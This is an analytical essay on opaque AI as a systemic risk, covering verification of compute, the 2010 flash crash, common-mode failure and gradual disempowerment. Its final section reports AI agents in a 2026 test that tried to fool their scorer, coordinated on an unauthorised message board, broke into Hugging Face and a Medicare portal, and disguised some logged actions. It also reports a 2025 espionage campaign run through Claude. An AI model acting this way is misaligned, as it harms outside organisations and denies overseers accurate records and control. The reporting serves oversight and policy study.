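# Opaque advanced AI as a systemic vulnerability, and whether international verification can address it

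## What makes an AI system unmonitorable, and what verification means

Advanced AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, learn their behaviour from large amounts of data rather than following rules written by programmers. The companies and governments that own these systems also keep much about them confidential. As a result, the people affected by these systems often cannot find out what they are doing or why, a condition called opacity.

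A society has a systemic vulnerability when one failure or attack can spread through many interdependent institutions or strike them all at once. States negotiated treaties in response to the dangers of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and some of those treaties provide for inspectors. A person could reasonably conclude that opaque AI makes societies vulnerable in this way but that inspection across borders could not help.

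### Three sources of opacity

Some opacity is simply secrecy. A company that trains a large model knows how many chips it used, how long they ran and what data went in. A foreign government knows none of this, and if the company rented its chips in a third country, the government may not learn that the training happened. Access to this information helps against secrecy, and it can come through a duty to report, an auditor with a right of entry or legal protection for employees who disclose it.

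Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on machine learning distinguished deliberate secrecy from technical inscrutability. Tshilidzi Marwala's *Rational Opacity* (United Nations University, 2026) discusses cases of the second kind, in which an AI system denies someone a loan or parole and even the engineers who built it cannot fully explain the decision. Access to the system would do little for that person, because a trained network is a very large collection of numbers, and a court given all of them still could not tell why the system decided as it did. The remedy is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Until that study succeeds, people can test the system from outside or keep it away from decisions that someone has a right to contest.

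Speed and volume can also overwhelm an observer, even one who has full access and understands each step. The physicist Steven Weinberg imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water and produced so much tape that nobody would know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) uses this example to show what happens when machines perform more steps than any group of people can follow. The remedy in such cases is either more machinery, such as software that reads the logs and raises an alarm, or a rule that slows the process enough for a person to step in.

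Humphreys also defined opacity more generally. A process is "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to trust the result. It is "essentially" opaque if the person could not know this, given the kind of creature he or she is. Opacity is therefore relative to a person or group, so a training run that a company keeps secret is opaque to the regulator but not to the company. Calling neural networks essentially opaque is probably too strong, since nobody has shown that interpretability must fail, and Humphreys allowed that new mathematics could make a currently opaque simulation transparent.

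Eric Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea of opacity to language models and adds that the person responsible must be able to survey the steps soon enough to act on them. The detection lag is the time between an event and when someone able to respond learns of it. Schliesser also worries that failures will be hard to investigate. Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators can work backwards from a crash, but language models have no equivalent. An investigator may therefore establish that a model's output contributed to a disaster without ever being sure which instruction or internal state produced that output.

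Schliesser thinks language models intensify an old problem, since rulers have always governed through bureaucracies they could not fully survey. One reader of his post objected that a ruler could at least send an auditor afterwards to find out why the bureaucracy had acted as it did, whereas no auditor can do that for a language model. Another pointed out that many models write out intermediate text while they work (their "chain of thought"), and that this text often shows why a model did something odd. Both seem right about some failures. The intermediate text helps when it is legible and complete, but neither is guaranteed.

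### What a verifier can check

Monitoring means collecting information about an activity. Verification requires a stated rule or claim, and means using that information to judge whether a party is keeping to it. For example, taking a satellite photograph of a data centre is monitoring, while using the photograph and other evidence to conclude that the centre stays below an agreed size is verification.

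The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists what an AI verifier might check: computing capacity, location, training data, adherence to declared protocols, and the industry where a system is used. For most purposes, these amount to checking the hardware, the workload running on it, and the behaviour of the resulting model.

Hardware is the easiest. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute, the processing done by AI chips, which engineers count in floating-point operations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives several reasons for starting there:

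- The most advanced AI needs compute in huge amounts, and the amount that goes into training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
- The chips sit in large clusters that are hard to hide, and an inspector can count them.
- A supplier can withhold a chip, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.
- One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, so a scheme needs the cooperation of relatively few firms.

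Inspectors could count chips somewhat as they count nuclear material, but the count would not show what the owner is doing with them. A workload is the job a set of chips is running, such as training a new model or inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers or actions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting meters that could report how much energy the chips draw and how they communicate over time. These readings might help distinguish one kind of workload from another, but they cannot verify the content of the computation. Confidential computing lets two parties run code they have both reviewed on data they keep private from each other, so that each learns only the result. The Board doubts that it would withstand every state's capabilities. Future chips might be able to verify any property of a computation without revealing secrets, but expert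 estimates for building them range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to never.

People mostly want to know how a model behaves, which is also the hardest thing to verify. A verifier can give the model questions or tasks and score the results, but must then infer how it behaves outside the test. Examining the model's inner workings would be better, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current interpretability techniques inadequate for proving anything reliable about them to another party. Even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify.

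Inspecting hardware and workloads addresses secrecy, but it doesn't make AI models any less inscrutable. A state could fully comply with a limit on chips and still train a model that does something terrible.

### From opacity to vulnerability

The argument that opaque AI makes societies vulnerable has three premises:

1. The AI system is capable enough to do large harm.
2. Nobody able to respond can observe what it is doing in time.
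3. The institutions exposed to it depend on each other.

If all three hold, a society has a systemic vulnerability. Whether anything ever exploits it is a further matter.

The capability premise matters because an opaque system that can do little is a nuisance rather than a hazard. Evidence that AI systems fail at the steps a serious attack requires, or that ordinary defences easily stop them, would refute the premise. The intrusions of 2025 and 2026, in which AI agents broke into organisations' computers, support it for cyberattacks but are weaker evidence for anything larger.

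The premise about observation depends mainly on the words "able to respond". If a process is opaque to the public but visible to an operator who can switch it off, the premise is false. Showing that nobody understands the system is not enough to establish the premise, because people can observe a system without understanding it. A bank can disconnect a model that is emptying accounts without knowing why it is doing so. A detection lag longer than the harm takes to happen would establish the premise, and a record of somebody with authority regularly finding out soon enough would refute it.

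The dependence premise explains why the damage would not stop with the first victim. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a hazard, such as an asteroid, from the vulnerability of the system it strikes, and criticises early catastrophe research for studying only hazards. In a tightly connected system, a small disruption can grow as it passes from one part to the next. The paper also reviews earlier work on "synchronous failure", which attributes global crises to the growing scale of human activity, increasing connection and declining diversity. For AI, the loss of diversity may matter most. If many institutions run the same model, one flaw can disable them together without having to spread, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

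Some feedbacks between systems are stabilising, so the effects of a shock die away. Showing that the institutions in question absorb shocks this way, or that their systems fail independently of one another, would refute the premise for those institutions. *The Fragile World Hypothesis* proposes instead that a certain kind of complexity leads to fragility, perhaps inevitably. That is a conjecture about the long run, and it settles little about any particular power grid or payment system.

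The capability and dependence premises can partly substitute for each other. The more a single event can destroy, the less its victims need to be connected, and at the extreme their connections hardly matter.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and none so far has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He then supposes that physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom thinks this was luck rather than the result of any policy.

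His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable means of solving global problems of cooperation, above all where national security is at stake.
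- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The argument about AI and dependent institutions does not depend on harm of that scale. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

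If such a technology did arrive, deterrence would fail against people who do not mind dying, and a ban on materials would fail if the materials were everywhere. The remaining option is to watch people closely enough to stop them. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers look into anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He adds that domestic surveillance would not restrain states that gain by striking first, and he names AI among the technologies that might create such an incentive. He proposes global governance for that case, with inspections as intrusive as the danger requires.

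Surveillance might do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent, and Bostrom concedes much of this objection. A surveillance system takes years to build, while the warning might come only days ahead, so a cautious society would have to build the system early and leave it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", since someone may later switch it on. His partial answer is a design in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only what the task requires. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this.

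Hobson and Corry (2023) argue the political side of the objection in *Existential security*. They say that whoever secures "humanity" must first decide who speaks for it, and they expect a powerful group of states to pass off its own interests as everyone's. They present Bostrom as an advocate of exceptional measures. This overstates his position, since he declines to give an overall verdict, but their worry does not depend on that reading. *Democratising Risk* calls the general problem "response risk", the danger that measures against extreme threats do net harm.

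Surveillance might even increase the threat. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims into wanting destruction, and that expanded policing could do the same even if the police mean well. His main illustration is a character in a novel, so the size of the effect is unknown. He would rather map technologies in advance and steer research away from the worst of them. The economist Robin Hanson doubts the premise that the threat is growing. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, and he warns against making policy from extreme cases. The absence of a trend so far is a fair reason to doubt that the danger is growing steadily, but a weaker reason to rule out a sudden jump, which the urn is meant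 to illustrate.

Most of these objections apply less to checks on data centres than to cameras round people's necks. In one scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the compute would confirm the notice before granting access. At first, the scheme would cover only very large training runs. States might still object, because the location and capacity of their data centres can reveal strategic secrets, but private citizens would hardly notice. This is true only while dangerous systems need large data centres. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run it without the developer's knowledge. If such a model became dangerous and small enough to run on ordinary computers, counting chips would not detect it,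 and enforcing a rule on its use would require watching the people who own the computers.

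## The flash crash of 2010 and the danger of shared automated systems

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within about half an hour. At its worst point, the flash crash had erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. The trading programs involved were simple compared with today's AI, but nobody watching could tell what they were doing collectively, and the damage spread from one market to another within minutes.

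### How the crash unfolded

The main account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades only on an electronic exchange run by CME Group.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes. Selling that many contracts had earlier taken the company more than five hours, when it used both people and more careful programs.

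High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought many of the contracts at first. These firms avoid holding large positions for long, so they soon began selling too, and with few other buyers, they sold to one another. In the fourteen seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The mutual fund company's program set its pace by trading volume, which this activity raised, so it sold faster just as real demand was disappearing. Standing offers to buy E-minis fell to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level.

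At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. This safeguard, called stop logic, takes effect when the waiting orders would push the price too far at once. CME Group (2010) says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and the SEC (2010), in slides it prepared that month, also dated the rebound from the pause. The mutual fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the rebound was not caused by an end to that selling.

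Shares meanwhile fell in a second wave. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets had bought cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall from futures to shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares used programs that switch off after a large price move, and many of these programs switched off at about the same time. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of the falling shares, but orders then went to other exchanges that had fewer buyers. CME Group recorded that shares in the consultancy Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after trading in the futures had resumed. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

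### What opacity caused, and what speed and coupling caused

Opacity probably helped drive the buyers away. A firm that sees prices plunge within minutes does not know whether someone has made a mistake or it has missed terrible news, so the safe response is to stop trading. More disclosure might have reassured some of these firms, but it does not always calm a market. Some banks are steadier when they keep details of their assets secret.

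But disclosure alone would probably not have prevented the fall, because nobody can read 27,000 trades in fourteen seconds and act on them. Trading was so fast that buyers who might have welcomed the low prices had no time to step in, and a large sale became a collapse. The collapse then spread from futures to shares through coupling, the tight connection between markets.

The pause supports this reading. Traders learned nothing about the seller from it, and nobody at the exchange needed to understand the algorithms for it to work. It gave other traders a few seconds, which seems to have been enough. This is a single episode, and the price might have turned at that moment anyway, but the timing suggests that the pause helped.

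The exchange had advantages that someone overseeing AI may lack. Public prices showed the harm as it happened, and the exchange could stop all trading in the E-mini from one place. The five-second pause caused little disruption, and exchanges could cancel the worst share trades afterwards. If an AI agent copies a company's confidential files, no price movement reveals the theft, and nobody can undo it.

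### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staffs blamed the interaction between the large sale and the fast traders. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disagreed and argued in a submission to regulators that the exchange had functioned properly. The 75,000 contracts in the sale were only about 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day. But CME Group had an obvious interest in concluding that its own market had worked, and the daily total matters less than the number of willing buyers at 2:45, which was tiny.

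*The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's order records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. They traded much as they had on the previous three days, keeping small positions and turning them over quickly. The study attributes the fall to a brief period when long-term investors wanted to sell far more than other long-term investors wanted to buy. Other traders would take the surplus only at a huge discount, until long-term buyers stepped in. These findings are compatible with much of the official account, since high-frequency firms can amplify a fall through their normal trading.

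In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty the following year. The official findings of 2010 had not mentioned him, and how much his orders contributed to the crash remains in dispute.

In his trade-press column *The Telltale Trade*, Daly denied that the problem was systemic. He thought that someone had made an ill-timed trade without knowing how much the market could absorb, and that it could have happened to anyone. That last point counts against his conclusion, because if any large investor could set off such a crash by accident, the weakness lay in the market as well as in the trade.

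### Circuit breakers and the audit trail

The US stock market already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, rules that stop trading after a large price move, but the flash crash was not quite deep enough to trigger them. Later that month the SEC described plans to pause trading in any single share whose price moved too far. The rule that eventually replaced those pauses keeps each share's price within a band around its recent average, and stops trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band. Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market to a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500, and falls of that size halted trading four times in March 2020.

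Futures exchanges have kept their own brief pauses. When equity futures dropped in December 2018, CME Group imposed several ten-second pauses, during which it accepted orders at a specified price but rejected orders to trade at any price. investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018) reports the exchange's claim that the drop would otherwise have been worse, which nobody can check directly. The Accenture trades of 2010 show how a pause can fail, because slowing trading in a share on one exchange achieves little if the orders go to another.

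Finding out what had happened took far longer than stopping it. The regulators published preliminary findings after twelve days, according to Schapiro and Gensler's *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010), and the full findings after nearly five months. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010) reports that the preliminary work alone used records of more than 19 billion traded shares and the best prices for over 7,800 securities on each exchange in every millisecond of the day.

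Investigators had no single record of orders across all the markets, so in 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, to build one. The resulting Consolidated Audit Trail tracks each order for US shares and options from placement to execution or cancellation. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) recounts that the SEC approved the plan in 2016, but the exchanges and FINRA did not report the system complete until July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

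The trail also cost far more than its planners expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget is still about $156 million after cuts. One reason is the growth in trading. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Critics also objected to a government database of investors' personal details, and the SEC has since removed those details. An investigator who finds a suspicious pattern must now ask the broker who the customer is.

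In 2025 an appeals court struck down the arrangement for sharing the trail's cost. In November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the trail and to pay its own costs of running it with money from Congress. Firms would still report substantially the same data. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the SEC still considers the trail necessary but thinks that its 29 owners have made it hard to manage.

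Firms have until the next morning to submit each day's data, so the audit trail cannot stop a crash in progress. It mainly reveals activity that would otherwise be hidden. If a language model had placed the orders, the trail would show every order but not why the model chose to sell.

### A worked example of common-mode failure

In 2010 the trouble spread from one firm's program to another's. A common-mode failure needs no such spreading. Suppose that ten banks each have a 1 per cent chance of a system failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* banks fail in the same year is

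C(10, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* banks out of ten. Adding the results for *k* from five to ten gives about 2.4 in 100 million. Now suppose that all ten banks run the same AI model, and that each bank fails exactly when the model does. The chance that five or more fail is then 1 in 100, roughly 400,000 times higher.

| | Ten independent systems | One shared model |
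|---|---|---|
| Average number of bank failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one bank fails in a year | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more banks fail in the same year | about 2.4 in 100 million | 1% |

The average bank is no less reliable with the shared model than with an independent system. Failures also look rarer, because at least one bank fails in about one year in ten with independent systems, but in only one year in a hundred with the shared model. A supervisor who looked only at the record of incidents might therefore prefer the shared model until the year it failed and all the banks stopped at once.

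Real institutions fall somewhere between these extremes. If only a tenth of each bank's risk comes from the shared model and the rest is independent, the chance of five or more failures is about 1 in 1,000. That is still some 40,000 times the chance if all the risk were independent. A small shared weakness can therefore account for most of the risk of a joint failure.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

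Buying from several AI companies reduces the risk of shared failure only if their models fail in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, which covered 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In the other, which covered 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for guessing.

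Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. Buying the best model from each of several firms may therefore provide less diversity than a buyer hopes.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which every employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If twenty employers ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each employer instead used a language model picked at random from a varied set, around 20 per cent got no interview.

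These figures measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong at the same time, so they do not give the chance that ten banks would fail together. A wrong answer in a test is also different from an outage, and two models that make the same errors may run on separate computers. The results are still evidence against assuming that models from different suppliers are independent.

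A test on Colombian law gives more direct evidence about using several models as a safeguard. If fifteen models each answered 80 per cent of questions correctly and erred independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models was right only 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model to trust.

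That study concludes that reliability must come from better models or from tying their answers to reliable sources, which is also the main argument against worrying about shared systems. If one excellent model replaced ten mediocre ones and failed a tenth as often, average losses would fall by nine-tenths. Its developer could also fix a flaw for everyone at once. When harms simply add up, as with errors in routine paperwork, the better shared model is usually the right choice. But some harms grow faster than the number of failures. If one bank fails, its customers can use another and healthy banks can lend to it, but neither remedy works if most banks fail at once. In the example above, the shared model would have to become about 400,000 times more reliable before a joint failure was as unlikely as with independent systems.

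### What financial regulators have found

The G20 countries created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to watch for risks that could spread across borders. In November 2024 it warned in *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence* that AI could increase systemic risk through risks such as reliance on a few suppliers, correlated market behaviour, cyberattacks and poorly governed models. The FSB also saw benefits in efficiency and compliance, and found that many financial firms were still cautious about generative AI.

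A year later the FSB examined the suppliers again and found that a small number of companies provide the specialised chips, cloud computing and pre-trained models behind generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI*. Ten banks with ten different AI products may therefore depend on one company several steps down the supply chain. The authorities' monitoring was at an early stage and limited by gaps in the data, so nobody could reliably measure how much banks' suppliers overlapped. In June 2026 the FSB called on financial institutions to adopt safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026).

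By then the emphasis had moved towards cyberattacks. In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent advances in frontier AI had increased the risks to cyber security and to firms' ability to keep operating. In August Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He called the cyber risk from frontier AI the most immediate concern for the global financial system. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that he told firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption through technology they share. The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability* reports that he also warned that dependence on a handful of providers could undermine confidence in the whole system. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, so his warnings and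 the Bank's report are not fully independent.

These warnings involve AI in two ways. An attacker's AI could exploit a flaw in ordinary software that many banks run, even if none of those banks used AI. Or the shared component could itself be an AI model, as in the worked example. Using several AI suppliers would help only with the second danger, and only to the extent that their models really differ.

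### Losing oversight without a crash

The flash crash was conspicuous, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that dependence on AI could erode human control without any comparable event to prompt a response. They start from the premise that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. For example, firms have a reason to make what people want because workers spend their wages, and governments that rely on taxes from human labour have a reason to listen to taxpayers.

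If AI does more of the work, these reasons weaken. A firm that keeps close human supervision will be slower and more expensive than one that lets its AI systems decide, so the firm that supervises less has a competitive advantage. People also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, so fewer of them can check or replace the machines. Companies that gain from the change can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

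A circuit breaker would not protect against a gradual decline in human supervision, because it needs a threshold and no single decision to supervise a little less would cross one. Stopping an automated system also becomes harder as dependence on it grows. A futures market can pause for five seconds with almost no disruption, but a bank that no longer employs anyone who can assess a loan would have to stop lending if it switched off its AI system.

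The argument still rests mostly on plausible steps rather than measurements, and the later steps are much less certain than the earlier ones. Competition pushes firms to cut costly supervision only where their rivals are free to cut it too. US regulators applied trading pauses and reporting duties to competing exchanges and brokers alike, so no firm could gain an advantage over its domestic rivals by omitting them. Similar rules could require every bank to keep staff who can work without its AI system, and to practise doing so. It is doubtful that governments would impose such rules without a crash to prompt them, since even after the 2010 crash the audit trail took fourteen years. A national rule would also leave firms exposed to foreign competitors not bound by it.

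## Two kinds of AI intrusion: a state's espionage campaign in 2025 and the runaway agents of 2026

Unlike the flash crash, a computer intrusion usually goes unnoticed while it is happening, and the people who could stop it may learn of it weeks later or not at all. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. In a 2025 campaign, spies directed agents to break into organisations' computers, and in 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' systems although nobody had told them to.

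A company that runs a model for customers can monitor them for misuse. When its own agents misbehave, the company at fault is also the one doing the monitoring, and outsiders depend on it to notice the problem and tell them.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, noticed that someone was using Claude to break into computer networks. The main account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into "a handful" of them.

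The operators picked the targets, and Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Claude surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

That percentage measures effort rather than control, since people still decided when to move from surveying a network to attacking it, where to use stolen passwords and which data to take. The model also sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

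### How Anthropic noticed, and how far to believe it

Anthropic could see the campaign because the operators had to use its service. They misled the model about their purpose and divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate, so anyone who checked a single request might have found nothing wrong. Anthropic eventually detected them through their sustained activity. Over the next ten days it closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Its report gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went undetected.

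They cannot check much else either. Anthropic named no victims, did not explain why it blamed China, and published no internet addresses or other traces that defenders could look for in their own records. It also has a commercial interest in showing that Claude is capable, and its report recommends that security teams use AI for defence.

Still, it is reasonable to believe that the campaign happened, because a company that wanted to advertise would probably not have chosen a story in which spies misused its product and the product made things up. The evidence for the attribution and the figure of 80 to 90 per cent is weaker, because it rests on Anthropic's word, although the authorities the company contacted may have seen more. Anthropic monitored the campaign, but nobody else can verify its account from what it published.

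### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's internal network. The company did not know which model the agents ran on. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still identified the intruder only as an "AI agent framework".

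The agents belonged to OpenAI, which explained in a technical report that August that it had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards used in its products. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity.

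Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for other ways to get a passing score.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

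OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack, on 21 July, as an attempt by the models to get the test answers. METR read the agents' intermediate text and concluded that most were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many identified the attack as outside their task but joined in anyway. At least one refused, and *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* quotes it calling the activity malicious.

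The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and some private data, and copied four private collections of code. They had administrative access to several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after they first ran code on one server. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets that other developers download.

### Who noticed, and who could have noticed sooner

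Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It uses language models to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the attack within days. The company then had other AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

OpenAI took longer to realise that it was involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security tool flagged strange activity inside OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and so discovered that its own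 agents were the attackers.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face emerged in OpenAI's research systems more than two months beforehand. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They shut it down and made repairs, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The attack began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them.

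OpenAI could often have learned what the agents intended without understanding the inside of a neural network, because the agents wrote it down and OpenAI had the text. It later ran the automatic reviewer from one of its products on some of the records, and the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This result is preliminary and comes from a company defending its products, but it fits the rest of the evidence. The agents produced far more text than people could read, OpenAI had not switched on the software that might have checked it, and the people who did receive warnings underestimated how serious they were.

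Better interpretability would therefore have helped less than a rule about what staff must do after an alert. The futures exchange in 2010 had such a rule built into its computers. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, but had to decide for themselves whether the evidence was serious enough.

### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate, which gave outsiders unusual access to a developer's internal records. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

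OpenAI also set the terms. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the analysis to 7–13 July. METR says the agreed period started on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about wording.

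Schliesser complained that language models have no flight recorder. OpenAI's transcripts served as one here, but the agents had tried to interfere with them. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its recorded actions. All the examples were small, and METR saw no agent alter the original store of records. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately use. Even so, an investigator of a future incident could not assume that the record was accurate.

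On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the investigation argued that OpenAI should not get credit for an independent inquiry on these terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, required by law if companies will not agree to it. METR has since called for independent inquiries into root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would examine which training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, which METR accepts could take months.

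### The Medicare portal

The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to search its old records, where it found an intrusion that nobody had noticed. Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, has a statistics website for researchers. An OpenAI agent was using it during an internal test to research public spending on medicine. After the site refused it some information, the agent broke in, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

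*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said the files contained aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

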